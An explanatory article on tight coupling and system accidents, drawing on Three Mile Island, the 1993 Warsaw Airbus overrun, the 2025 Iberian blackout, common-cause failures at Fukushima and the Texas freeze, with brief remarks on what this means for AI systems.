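# Tight coupling between people, technology and environment: lessons from disasters for automated and AI-driven systems

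## What does it mean for people, technology and environment to be tightly coupled?

Two parts of a system are tightly coupled when there is little slack between them, so a change in one quickly forces a change in the other. Slack is the spare time, stock, capacity or alternative routes that absorb a disturbance before it reaches the next part. Engineers and organisation researchers use both terms for power stations, aircraft, chemical plants and hospitals, and more recently for software and AI. Each of these is a sociotechnical system, made up of machines and the people, organisations and rules that run them. Its physical surroundings, such as a river, a road or a hot engine room, affect both the machines and the people.

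Most of the vocabulary comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow and his book *Normal Accidents* (1984, new edition 1999). Perrow started from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where several faults, none serious on its own, led to a partly melted reactor core. He concluded that the danger lay in the connections between the parts. He described those connections by their coupling, which can be tight or loose, and their interaction, which can be linear or complex.

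### Coupling and interaction

Perrow's marks of tight coupling come down to these:

- Processing cannot wait. Reactions in a chemical plant happen almost at once, and nobody can put them on hold until someone is free to attend to them.
- The steps run in a fixed order. A university, by contrast, can let students take many of their courses in a different sequence.
- Only one method reaches the goal. In a loosely coupled system there are several.
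- Supplies, equipment and staff have little slack. A loosely coupled organisation can waste some of each without great cost.
- Buffers, backups and substitutes exist only where designers put them in beforehand. In a loosely coupled system people have a better chance of finding some on the spot.

People can sometimes improvise even in a tightly coupled system. At Three Mile Island, the staff kept coolant moving with two pumps that were not designed to cool a core. One failed rather quickly under the radiation, and the other ran for days, until the water circulated by itself. But such chances are few, and nobody can plan on them. Loose coupling does not guarantee safety either. Perrow observed that designers of loosely coupled systems tend to trust in lucky substitutes and leave out even obvious safety devices. The quickest way to tell whether a system is tightly coupled is usually to look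 at its time limits. PSNet's notice of *Normal Accidents*, on a US government site about patient safety, describes many health care organisations as complex but only hospitals as tightly coupled, because a tightly coupled process must finish within a certain period once it begins.

Linear interactions are those that people expect or can at least see, such as one step of production feeding the next. A crane dropping its load on a boiler is unplanned, but the operator who sees the hook fail knows what will follow, and can try to keep heavy loads away from the boiler. Complex interactions are unplanned, or planned but so rarely used that people have forgotten them, and those involved cannot see or understand them at the time. Interactive complexity is the presence of many such interactions. It comes from parts that stand close together, components that several subsystems share, feedback loops,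 controls that affect one another, and instruments that give only indirect readings. For example, if a chemical plant uses waste heat from one stage to warm another, trouble in one stage can spread to the other. On an assembly line, by contrast, a failure in the middle will not interact in a surprising way with a failure near the end.

Both dimensions are matters of degree, and the large majority of interactions are linear even in the most complex plant. With that caution, Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* sorts systems into a two-by-two chart. The examples below come from that chart.

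| | Mostly linear interactions | More complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, power grids, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, most manufacturing, the post office | Universities, welfare agencies, research firms |

A dam is tightly coupled and easy to understand. When part of it fails, everyone can see why, though they may be unable to stop the failure from spreading. A university has many unexpected interactions, and even values them, but it is loosely coupled, so it can replace an absent teacher or reverse a mistaken decision. The trouble arises in systems that combine tight coupling with complex interactions, because people need time to work out what is happening and the system does not allow it. Fast processes in a fixed order favour central control in these systems, since only the top of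 the organisation has a view of the whole, but puzzling local faults are better handled by the operators nearest to them. Perrow found no clear way to have both, short of a massive redesign that would sacrifice efficiency.

Coupling and interactive complexity may be less separate than they look on the chart. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that tight coupling itself creates interactive complexity, because a change in one part affects so many others. If so, a dam or a power grid could move towards the dangerous cell as its owners remove slack. Perrow placed the systems by judgement, and researchers still dispute whether those in the dangerous cell have more accidents.

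Coupling also depends on where one draws the boundary. A nuclear plant can be tightly coupled inside and loosely coupled to everything outside it. When the year 2000 began, many computers mishandled the new date. Some cash machines, credit card systems and power plants failed, but the failures did not spread. Extensive repair work beforehand had helped, and Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than he and many others had thought. In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy expect the separation between AI systems to break down as different algorithms come to interact directly, forming tightly coupled systems whose capacity for harm nobody can predict.

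### System accidents and component failures

In a system accident, several parts or small failures interact in a way nobody expected, and the interaction causes the damage. In a component-failure accident, one part fails and the consequences follow in ways people already understood. A dam that bursts because a section gave way is a component-failure accident, however many people it kills.

Perrow called system accidents "normal" because he thought them inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, not because he thought them frequent. He compared them to dying, which is normal for everyone but happens only once. In *How Complex Systems Fail*, the physician Richard Cook explains that they are rare because a catastrophe requires several small failures together, none of which is sufficient alone. Backups stop most faults early, and people working in the system usually catch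 the rest.

The class of "normal accidents" is narrower than the term's fame suggests. Perrow left out the Challenger space shuttle, Chernobyl, the Bhopal gas disaster and the Exxon Valdez oil spill because in each case designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes. He wrote that component failures are vastly more common. Dulac and colleagues object that parts can also interact dangerously when none of them has failed.

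### Three Mile Island

The accident began at about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, in the non-nuclear section of Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* describes the sequence. The main pumps that sent water to the steam generators stopped. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to bring it down. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open while the control room instruments indicated that it had shut. Cooling water escaped as steam without the operators knowing.

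The operators had no gauge for the water level over the core, so they inferred it from the level in the pressurizer, the tank that controls the system's pressure. That level was high, and they had been trained not to let the pressurizer fill completely, so they cut back the emergency cooling water. When the main coolant pumps began to vibrate, they turned those off too. The water level in the reactor vessel dropped, the core overheated, and by Perrow's account more than half of it melted.

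Someone closed a backup valve 2 hours and 22 minutes after the leak began. Very little radiation escaped. The two million people nearby received an average dose of about 1 millirem, compared with 6 for a chest X-ray, and studies detected no effect on their health.

Perrow counted four failures at Three Mile Island. Three had happened before, the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, and the staff could easily have handled any one of them on its own. The NRC lists worker errors among the causes, along with faulty equipment and poor design. Perrow argues that the operators followed their training and were acting on misleading readings. Neither disputes the sequence of events, but Perrow's view of blame is more convincing because, by the NRC's own account, the staff did not know about the leak and could not tell whether water covered the core.

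### The three links

The trouble in the Three Mile Island control room arose in the link between people and machine. People learn about the machine's state from readings, lights and alarms, and they act on it through commands, settings and repairs. In this case, the operators received a false indication and responded sensibly to it by reducing the water, and both the indication and the response were harmful.

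Heat, pressure, water, force and leaked substances pass between a machine and its surroundings. Perrow wrote that even the most linear system has one source of complex interactions, its environment, because the environment affects many parts at once.

The link between environment and people is the easiest to forget. Light, noise, heat and smoke affect people, and so does what they know or believe about the place they are in. The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) describes how a fire in a nuclear plant can hamper operators who must leave the control room to work a valve by hand. Smoke or toxic gas may slow them. Breathing apparatus obscures their vision, and some people find it uncomfortable. People also change the environment. Firefighters leave water on the floor, lay hoses across the route, shout instructions over the noise and get in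 the operators' way.

An accident to the tanker Dauntless Colocotronis, which Perrow retells, involved all three links. The ship grazed a submerged wreck while travelling up the Mississippi near New Orleans. Some charts gave the wrong position for the wreck, and its charted depth dated from a time when the river was high, so the crew had a false picture of the river before the collision. The wreck cut a gash in the hull where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, where the heat thinned it and made it flow faster. It then leaked around a shaft into the engine room and evaporated into an explosive gas, which a spark ignited.

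The crew turned water hoses on the fire, perhaps without realising that oil was burning, and the water spread the oil and broke it into finer, more flammable particles. A fire door that someone had tied open let the fire through. When a trained fire crew later opened a door in that part of the ship, a series of explosions drove them back. Three small, empty gas cylinders stored behind the door had burst in the heat, but the fire crew blamed gas from the oil and gave up on the area.

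Perrow did not think an obvious rule would have prevented this. Moving the empty cylinders elsewhere would hardly have made the ship safer, since nobody could know where the next fire would be. The crew could not tell from the slight jar of the wreck that oil was on its way to the engine room, and several minutes passed before they knew of the fire.

### The time margin

The time margin measures how tight these links are. It is the time left before harm occurs, minus the time a person or safeguard needs to notice, understand and act.

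A tank with 600 litres of spare room and a net inflow of 20 litres a minute overflows in 600 ÷ 20 = 30 minutes. If an operator needs 3 minutes to notice the rising level, 4 to work out which valve is responsible and 3 to reach and close it, the response takes 10 minutes and the time margin is 20. With half the spare room and twice the net inflow, the tank overflows in 300 ÷ 40 = 7.5 minutes. The same operator, working just as well as before, now has a margin of minus 2.5 minutes, and 100 litres spill before the valve closes.

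The slack in this example is the tank's spare volume, and the inflow rate determines how many minutes it lasts. The operator can also run out of time because the problem takes longer to understand. With the larger tank and slower inflow, the operator has 30 minutes. If a faulty gauge stretches the time needed to understand the problem from 4 minutes to 25, the full response takes 31. Three Mile Island was closer to this second pattern. The automatic shutdown took seconds, but serious core damage took roughly two hours to develop, and the operators spent that time acting on a mistaken understanding of the plant's condition.

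NRC's guidance on fires does this calculation in much the same way. It compares the available time, from the appearance of a cue until harm occurs, with the time needed for diagnosis and implementation. Implementation includes fetching equipment, travelling to the spot and checking that the action has worked. A crew that succeeds in one attempt out of three has shown that an action is feasible, but the action is reliable only if different crews succeed repeatedly under somewhat varying conditions. NRC therefore asks for extra time to cover what a drill cannot reproduce, such as a locked door, a stiff handwheel or a colleague on the far side of the plant. Without it, a small positive margin on paper may disappear in practice. The available time is also counted only from a cue, and a stuck valve that registers as closed does not provide one.

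### Why designers choose tight coupling

Designers give up slack because it costs money and slows things down. Perrow granted that tight coupling may be necessary for the most economical operation and the highest throughput. American power companies scaled up a small reactor design from the nuclear navy to gain economies of scale, reaching a size he judged unsafe, while Canada's reactors are reportedly more forgiving and far less efficient. Competition adds to the pressure to run plants hotter, faster and bigger. Removing slack saves money every day, and the smaller tank in the example works just as well as the larger one until the inflow rises. Dulac and colleagues agree that designers accept tight coupling and complexity for greater functionality and efficiency, but add that simpler, decoupled designs can usually achieve the same basic goals, so the coupling is a choice about how much risk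 to accept.

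## How can a system fail when every part does its job?

Some accidents, unlike the one at Three Mile Island, don't begin with faulty equipment. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who disputes Perrow's view that system accidents are inevitable, told the trade magazine Control that accidents increasingly occur "even though nothing failed". She blamed interactive complexity and tighter coupling, both made worse by software.

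A jet's runway overrun in Warsaw in 1993 and the blackout of Spain and Portugal in April 2025 both came close to being failures in which every part did its job, but in each case investigators also found people or equipment that fell short of the rules.

### Accidents as failures of control

Investigators have traditionally explained an accident as a chain of events, each causing the next. Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) accepts that this works well when physical components fail in fairly simple systems. For other systems, it proposes STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), in which safety means keeping a system within limits, such as a band of permitted voltages, and accidents happen when those limits are not enforced. Leveson's definition, quoted in the blog post *Accident analysis and systems thinking* (2016), covers every level of control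 in development and operation, so it includes managers and regulators as well as operators.

In a control loop, a controller takes actions that change a process and receives measurements of the process as feedback. The controller can be a person, a computer or an organisation. To choose actions well, it needs a picture of the process, which Leveson calls a process model. This covers the current state of the process, the ways that state can change, and the relations between its variables. A pilot keeps this model in their head, while a computer may store it as a few values and rules.

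In a room heated under thermostat control, the thermostat is the controller, switching the heater is the action, the room is the process, and the thermometer supplies the feedback. If the afternoon sun falls on the thermostat, the thermometer correctly measures a warm patch of wall and the thermostat correctly keeps the heater off, so the people in the room are cold. Every component works, but the wall is no longer the same temperature as the room.

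Each part of a loop can go wrong with nothing broken:

- The controller may follow a rule that suits most situations but not the present one. Where two controllers share a process, each may leave a task to the other, or their commands may conflict.
- The action may be unsafe in any of four ways, on Leveson's list. Nobody takes an action that safety requires, or someone takes a harmful one. The right action may also come at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it may stop too soon or continue too long.
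- The process may change because of something outside the loop, or respond more slowly than the controller expects.
- The feedback may be missing or late, or it may be an accurate reading of the wrong quantity.

Any of these can give the controller a false picture of the system, so that sensible choices do harm, as when the operators at Three Mile Island cut back the cooling water. Tight coupling makes this worse because each step around the loop takes time, so an action that was right when the controller chose it can be wrong by the time it takes effect.

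Almost any accident can be described afterwards as "inadequate control", so the label alone explains little. The model is useful when it leads an investigator to a specific delay or a missing measurement. Engineers also use it to analyse hazards before anything has gone wrong.

### A landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres further on. One pilot and one passenger died, and 68 people survived. Poland's Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw reconstructed the landing second by second in its *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994).

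An A320 has three ways to slow down on the ground. Spoilers are panels that rise from the wings and destroy their lift, which puts the aircraft's weight on its wheels. Thrust reversers redirect the engines' force forwards, and the wheels have brakes. Spoilers or reversers that opened fully in flight could cause a crash, so the designers made both depend on signs that the aircraft had landed. The spoilers would rise only if the shock absorbers on both main legs were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or if the wheels on both legs were turning at more than 72 knots. The reversers depended on the shock absorbers alone. The wheel brakes had a separate condition, also based on wheel speed. The pilots could not override the logic for the spoilers and reversers.

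The crew had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and flew about 20 knots faster than normal, the most that Lufthansa's manual allowed in such conditions. They also banked slightly to the right against a crosswind. The right leg touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, but the left leg did not register contact until nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. During those nine seconds, the extra speed kept the wings lifting, so the left shock absorber carried too little weight, and the water on the runway probably kept the wheels from spinning up. The spoilers and reversers then came on, followed about four seconds later by the brakes. When the left leg registered contact, 1,275 metres of runway remained, about 310 metres less than the aircraft needed by the commission's calculation.

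The switches on the legs gave correct readings. The designers had treated compressed shock absorbers as the sign that the aircraft was on the ground, but in a fast, light, one-sided touchdown an aircraft can be on the ground before both shock absorbers compress. When the pilots felt the bump of the right leg, they wrongly thought both legs were down and tried to brake. They also had outdated wind information, because the control tower had used delayed data to report a moderate crosswind while a cold front was crossing the airport. At touchdown the tailwind was 18 knots, above the aircraft's limit of 10.

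Even so, the commission named the crew's decisions as the cause and treated the braking logic and gaps in the manual as influences on those decisions. It had good grounds for this, because the cockpit display showed the tailwind, the pilots had talked about the changing wind, and they could still have broken off the landing. Extra speed was a reasonable response to windshear, but a poor one when combined with a tailwind and a late touchdown on a wet runway. The manual did not help the pilots see this, since it permitted the extra speed without giving a way to work out how much more runway it would use. The commission also recommended that Airbus study an emergency override, so it evidently thought the logic could be safer.

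### Voltage and reactive power

The Iberian blackout also turned on devices that responded correctly to their own measurements, but on a grid serving more than 50 million people.

Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through a line. Spain's main transmission lines run at about 400,000 volts (400 kV), and the voltage has to stay within a band around that figure. Excess voltage damages equipment, so power plants have relays, automatic switches that disconnect the plant when the voltage at a nearby point passes a threshold.

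Grids carry alternating current, which swings back and forth 50 times a second in Europe. During each swing, coils and long lines store a little energy in their magnetic and electric fields and then give it back. This energy does no lasting work, but its movement, called reactive power, affects the voltage. Engineers measure reactive power in megavars (MVAr) and active power, which lights lamps and turns motors, in megawatts (MW). Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage around it, and equipment that supplies reactive power raises it.

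A shunt reactor is a large coil, unrelated to a nuclear reactor, that operators connect to the grid to absorb reactive power. A long transmission line supplies reactive power whenever it is switched on and absorbs more of it as it carries more current, so a lightly loaded line tends to push the voltage up. Reactive power travels poorly over long distances, so something in the same region has to absorb any surplus.

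### How the Spanish grid lost its slack

ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission grid operators, appointed a 49-member expert panel to investigate. Engineers from two grid companies unaffected by the blackout led the panel, which published its final report on 20 March 2026 and found no single cause. On its summary page, *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), ENTSO-E describes the event as the first of its kind.

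Twice in the half hour before the collapse, power swung back and forth across the grid. The panel traced the first episode, from 12:03 to 12:08, to a power-electronic converter in southern Spain. In the second, from 12:19 to 12:22, whole regions of the European grid moved against one another. Operators in Spain and France followed their agreed procedure by cutting Spain's exports, reconnecting lines inside Spain and changing the control mode of the direct-current link to France. The slides of ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) record that these measures damped the swings but also raised the voltage, though it stayed within the operating range.

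*The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) explains the side effect of the operators' correction. A newly connected line supplies reactive power of its own, and lower exports reduce the current, so the lines absorb less reactive power. The operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors because the voltage fell low during the swings.

Four further conditions left little to hold the voltage down. Most large wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, which means they absorbed reactive power in constant proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. At a typical setting of 0.98, a plant absorbs about 20 MVAr for every 100 MW it produces, so its absorption falls whenever its output falls, even if the voltage is already too high. Spanish rules at the time required this arrangement. EPRI (2025), an American electricity research institute, pointed out that Spain had for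 many years required plants to be able to control voltage but had not used that ability.

Conventional power stations were supposed to adjust their reactive power to the voltage, but the rule set no time limit, and plants that fell short faced no penalty. The panel found that several had met their reference value less than 75% of the time that morning.

The third condition was manual switching. At 12:32 the operators had about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity connected. The rest was available, but someone had to decide to use it and then connect it.

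Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV, above the harmonised European limit of 420 kV. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the final report, adds that some plants had relays set to disconnect them below even those levels, and some relays did so immediately instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass.

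### The sequence from 12:32:57 to 12:33:21

From 12:32:00 the voltage rose at many points. Over the next 48 seconds, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW and, because they ran at a fixed power factor, also absorbed about 100 MVAr less reactive power. Smaller wind and solar units also reduced output or disconnected, removing about another 208 MW before the large disconnections began. The panel could not establish why these smaller units did so.

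| Time | What happened | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnected wind and solar plants | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnected | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants disconnected in Segovia, Huelva, Badajoz, Seville and Cáceres | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency was falling, and Spain and Portugal began to lose step with the rest of Europe | |
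| 12:33:21 | All the alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco were out of service | |

The three groups add up to 2,010 MW in 21 seconds. The figure for the last group may be too low, since Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* puts it at more than 1,100 MW, based on the fall in frequency. No generator in Portugal disconnected before 12:33:18. The direct-current link to France disconnected last, at 12:33:24, and the whole system was then without power. Parts of Spain had no electricity for up to 16 hours.

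The first disconnection shows how a relay can act when the grid seems healthy. The voltage on the transmission side of the Granada transformer was 417.9 kV, which is within even the stricter European limit. But relays often measure the voltage on the plant's side of a transformer, where grid operators often have no reading. A transformer's ratio depends on a setting that changes slowly, in steps. If it had been set to give the plant 5% more voltage when the grid's voltage was low, then with 417.9 kV on the grid, 4.5% above nominal, the plant's side would have been almost 10% above nominal. Albustami and Taha therefore argue that operators should watch the voltage at the relay as well as on the grid.

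The collapse was also too fast for the high voltage to count as a violation on the official scale for grid incidents. The voltage must stay high for 30 seconds to count, and in Spain it spent 16 seconds above 110% of its nominal value, according to a passage of the final report that a legal blog reposted as *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026).

The expert panel could not determine what caused most of the disconnections after Granada, according to The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026). The panel still describes the sequence as a cascade of overvoltage disconnections, which fits the timing and the recorded rise in voltage.

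### Why load shedding could not help

Grids have an automatic defence against a sudden shortage of generation. When consumption exceeds production, the frequency of the alternating current drops below 50 cycles a second. Relays then disconnect blocks of customers until consumption and production balance again. Both Spain and Portugal had such schemes, and the panel confirmed that they worked as designed.

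They were measuring the wrong quantity for this emergency. The frequency fell because high voltage was causing generators to disconnect. Cutting off customers doesn't lower the voltage and can raise it further, because their equipment stops absorbing reactive power and the lines carry less current. Albustami and Taha note that overvoltages were widespread before and during the load shedding. In Leveson's terms, the scheme's model of the grid included only one danger, too little generation, and its response was correct for that model.

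Significantly more inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal in step with Europe either, according to the panel's conclusion quoted in UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*. Inertia is the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist a change of speed, and it slows a fall in frequency. The panel's simulations indicated that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

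### People, technology and surroundings

Some of the causes pushed the voltage up, and others left less room or time to correct it.

| | Pushed the voltage up | Left less room or time |
|---|---|---|
| People | Operators cut exports and reconnected lines to damp the swings, and disconnected reactors when the voltage was low | Operators switched reactors by hand; regulators allowed 435 kV and set no speed for generators' response; some plant owners set relays to disconnect too early |
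| Technology | A converter started the first swing; plants at a fixed power factor absorbed less as their output fell | Relays measured voltages that operators could not see; load shedding depended on frequency |
| Surroundings | Plentiful sun in the south-west and local solar generation left the main lines lightly loaded; swings in the wider European grid led to the damping measures | Rooftop solar panels, mostly unmonitored, disconnected as the voltage rose |

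The sorting is rough, since a fixed power factor is a machine setting that regulators chose. The weather matters only because so much generation now depends on it, and Maturana and Blackburn (2026) reported for Euronews that the blackout revived doubts about Spain's reliance on renewable energy. ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, answered at the launch of the final report that the problem was voltage control, not renewables, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026). The evidence supports Cortinas on the main point. The same solar plants could have helped hold the voltage down if the rules had required their inverters, the electronics that connect them to the grid, to respond to it.

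Companies disagree more sharply about the part people played in the blackout. Insurance Journal's *Spain Reveals Details of Chain Reaction That Caused Outage* (2025) reports that the Spanish government's inquiry found the grid operator had only 11 generating units available for voltage control, the lowest number that year, and that nearly all of them performed worse than expected. Each side can find support in these findings. Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026) reports that the utilities' association, Aelec, blames the operator, Red Eléctrica, for running the system that day with so few conventional generators and for not acting on earlier warnings. Red Eléctrica denies wrongdoing. It attributed the blackout to an accumulation of circumstances far beyond the "N-1" criterion, the rule that a grid must survive the loss of any one element (Red Eléctrica,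 2025).

The expert panel, which included a representative of Red Eléctrica, did not assign liability. Its findings do not fully support either side's account. The operator and the power stations shared the task of controlling voltage. The operator scheduled too little voltage control for the conditions, and some stations delivered less than their reference values. Many other parts, including the fixed-power-factor plants and the load-shedding relays, did what their rules required. The panel judged that no single factor would have brought the system down.

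### How the loop closed

In a correcting loop, a change triggers a response that opposes it. When voltage is high, for example, a generator absorbs more reactive power or an operator connects a reactor, and the voltage falls. In self-reinforcing feedback, a change leads to more of the same change. In Spain, high voltage made a plant disconnect, so it stopped absorbing reactive power and the voltage rose at the plants still connected.

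The Granada disconnection removed 165 MVAr of absorption. Suppose, with invented figures for the rest, that each 25 MVAr lost raises the voltage at nearby plants by 1 kV. The voltage then rises by 165 ÷ 25 = 6.6 kV. A plant whose relay has a 5 kV margin disconnects, and one with a 10 kV margin stays connected. But if the first plant was absorbing 100 MVAr, losing it adds another 4 kV, for a total rise of 10.6 kV, and the second plant disconnects too. If both plants had had 12 kV margins, the cascade would have stopped at Granada. Whether a disturbance spreads therefore depends on how much absorption each disconnection removes, how strongly that loss affects the other plants, and how close they are to their thresholds.

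Several other effects reinforced the same feedback loop. Rooftop panels disconnected on high voltage, so homes drew more power from the transmission grid. This changed the power flows and reduced the current on some lines, which raised the voltage again. With fewer generators running, Iberia's grid was also less tightly synchronized with the rest of Europe's, until the two fell out of step.

The correcting loop ran partly through people and was too slow. An operator has to notice the voltage, choose a reactor and switch it in. The panel concluded that manual control could not keep up in the last 38 seconds and that only automatic equipment could have limited the voltage. Such equipment typically responds in a few tenths of a second or less. A relay may be set to disconnect a plant after a second or less, and some in Spain had no delay. Operators had 19 seconds between the disconnections at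 Granada and Badajoz, and about one second between Badajoz and the next group. People had helped make the grid vulnerable over half an hour, but the final loop involved only relays, plants and lines.

*The Race between Protection and Control* (Albustami, Almassalkhi and Taha, 2026) tested how much such a loop depends on time. In one simulated network with 39 connection points, the loss of a single load pushed a plant's relay past its threshold. The relay was set to wait 0.16 seconds before disconnecting the plant. With no countermeasure, the plant disconnected and nine others followed. When plants quickly absorbed an extra 48 MVAr of reactive power, the relay reset 0.028 seconds before the wait ended, and every plant stayed connected.

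When relays waited only 0.05 seconds, even all 300 MVAr of the network's fastest devices could not protect every plant against every disturbance tested. The researchers deliberately gave the plants small margins, so the figures do not describe Spain. They also assumed that relays reset as soon as the voltage drops back below the threshold. Requiring the voltage to fall another 2% before a relay resets can change the reserve needed as much as changing the waiting time does.

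## How can the environment defeat several safeguards at once?

In Spain, each plant that disconnected raised the voltage at the plants still running. Safeguards can also fail together without affecting one another, when the same flood or frost reaches all of them. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several safeguards they had assumed were independent. Such failures make backups less effective, and adding backups is the most common way to make a system safer.

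### The arithmetic of backups

A plant might have two backup generators, each of which fails to start once in every 100 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, meaning that one generator's failure doesn't make the other's more likely, both fail once in 100 × 100 = 10,000 demands. Three such generators would all fail together once in a million demands.

The multiplication is wrong whenever the failure of one generator makes failure of the other more likely. Both may burn the same dirty fuel, a mechanic may have made the same mistake twice, or a river may flood the basement where they both stand. The usual correction is the beta-factor model, which became the de facto choice, according to Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, because the safety standard IEC 61508 includes it. Let Q be the probability that one generator fails when needed, and β (beta) the share of those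 failures that come from a common cause. The model assumes that a common cause disables every generator and that all other failures are independent:

P(both fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

With Q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this gives 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.001081, or about once in 925 demands. That is almost eleven times the rate given by simple multiplication.

| Number of generators | All fail together, if independent | All fail together, if a tenth of failures share a cause |
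|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 |

The third generator hardly helps, because the common cause disables it too. Halving β to 0.05 with only two generators lowers the chance that both fail to about 1 in 1,690, so an owner would gain more by moving one generator to a separate building than by buying another. The same arithmetic applies wherever many similar machines meet the same conditions, such as robotaxis in a citywide blackout or AI models that share errors.

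Making the backups different from one another lowers β, though less reliably than it may seem. NRC guidance cautions that a different manufacturer does not necessarily mean a different design, and even different kinds of device can share a weakness. BARPI's *NaTech* (2025), from the French government bureau that analyses industrial accidents, describes a fuel depot in Normandy where water froze in a drain line in February 2021 and the thaw broke a seal. About 42 cubic metres of flammable liquid escaped into the basin around the tank. Neither the gas detector nor the liquid detector in the basin gave an alarm. The leak was small and the gas detector was badly placed for it. The liquid evaporated before it reached the liquid detector at the basin's lowest point.

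A single value of β also averages ordinary days with disasters. If a site loses outside power once in ten years and has the two generators above, its owner would expect a total loss of power once in 10 × 925 = 9,250 years. But if a flood that comes once in 1,000 years cuts the outside power and disables both generators, the site loses all power about once in 900 years. The owner's estimate was about ten times too long because the flood creates the need for the generators and disables them at the same time.

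During Hurricane Harvey in 2017, a flood defeated several safeguards at once at Arkema's chemical plant near Houston. IGEDD, the French government's environmental inspectorate, describes the case in a study of natural hazards at industrial sites. The plant stored organic peroxides, which have to stay cold or they break down and catch fire. About 1.5 metres of water cut the electricity and flooded the two backup power units, which stood too low. Staff had moved the peroxides into refrigerated trucks, but the trucks could not leave because the roads were flooded. The contents of three of the nine trucks ignited. Everyone within two kilometres had to leave, and about twenty emergency workers went to hospital after breathing the fumes.

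### Fukushima Daiichi

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, on Japan's Pacific coast, had six reactors, three of which were running when a magnitude 9 earthquake struck offshore on the afternoon of 11 March 2011. Those three shut down automatically, but a reactor still needs cooling after shutdown because radioactive material in its fuel keeps decaying and producing heat. The earthquake cut the plant's outside power. The emergency generators started, and the safeguards worked for about 50 minutes.

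Then a tsunami about 14 metres high reached the site, where Units 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 metres above sea level. Water filled the basements that held most of the generators and the switchgear, the panels that distribute electricity to pumps and valves. Two generators cooled by air instead of seawater stayed dry on the ground floor of a separate building, but the water flooded their switchgear, so their electricity could not reach the reactors. Another air-cooled generator, at Unit 6, survived together with its switchgear, and staff used it to help cool Units 5 and 6. Fuel melted in Units 1, 2 and 3 but not in Units 5 and 6. TEPCO, which ran the plant, acknowledged in its *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* (2011) that almost all the equipment and power sources meant for an accident had lost their functions.

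The earthquake and tsunami hampered the people too. The batteries at Units 1 and 2 flooded, and the control rooms lost their lighting and instruments. Operators worked by torchlight, and staff collected car batteries to get readings of pressure and water level. Outdoors, debris lay across the site, and aftershocks and new tsunami warnings interrupted the work. TEPCO sent generator trucks, but damaged and crowded roads delayed them. Workers had only just connected a truck to Unit 2 the next afternoon when a hydrogen explosion at Unit 1 wrecked the cable.

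The same cause reduced the time margin in three ways. Without electricity for cooling, less time remained before the fuel overheated. Without gauges, operators needed longer to understand what was happening, and at Unit 1 they did not know for hours that a backup cooling system had largely stopped. Blocked roads then slowed the response.

*Overview of Accident at the Fukushima Dai-ichi Nuclear Power Station*, by a Japanese government committee, describes the plant's emergency plan, which provided for one on-site response centre with teams for tasks such as recovery, infrastructure and medical treatment. On 11 March 2011, that centre had to handle emergencies at several reactors at once. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) later concluded that operators were not fully prepared to lose power and cooling at several units together, according to a summary by ICSF, an organisation that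 supports fishing communities. A plan can rely on one reactor's staff and equipment to help another only if the same disaster does not disable both.

### Texas, February 2021

Cold can defeat several safeguards at once, as water did at Fukushima, and over a much larger area. An arctic front reached Texas in mid-February 2021, and daily lows fell as much as 40 to 50 degrees Fahrenheit below average. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, and FERC, the federal energy regulator, traced what followed in their joint *February 2021 Cold Weather Report*.

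Demand for electricity in most of Texas set a winter record of 69,871 MW on the evening of 14 February. As people turned up their heating, power stations began to fail. Instruments, pipes and wind turbine blades froze. Gas wells also froze or lost electricity, and gas production in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana fell by more than half. Many power stations had no firm contract for the gas they burned. For over two days, an average of 34,000 MW of generation, nearly half the record demand, was unavailable in the area run by ERCOT, the main Texas grid operator.

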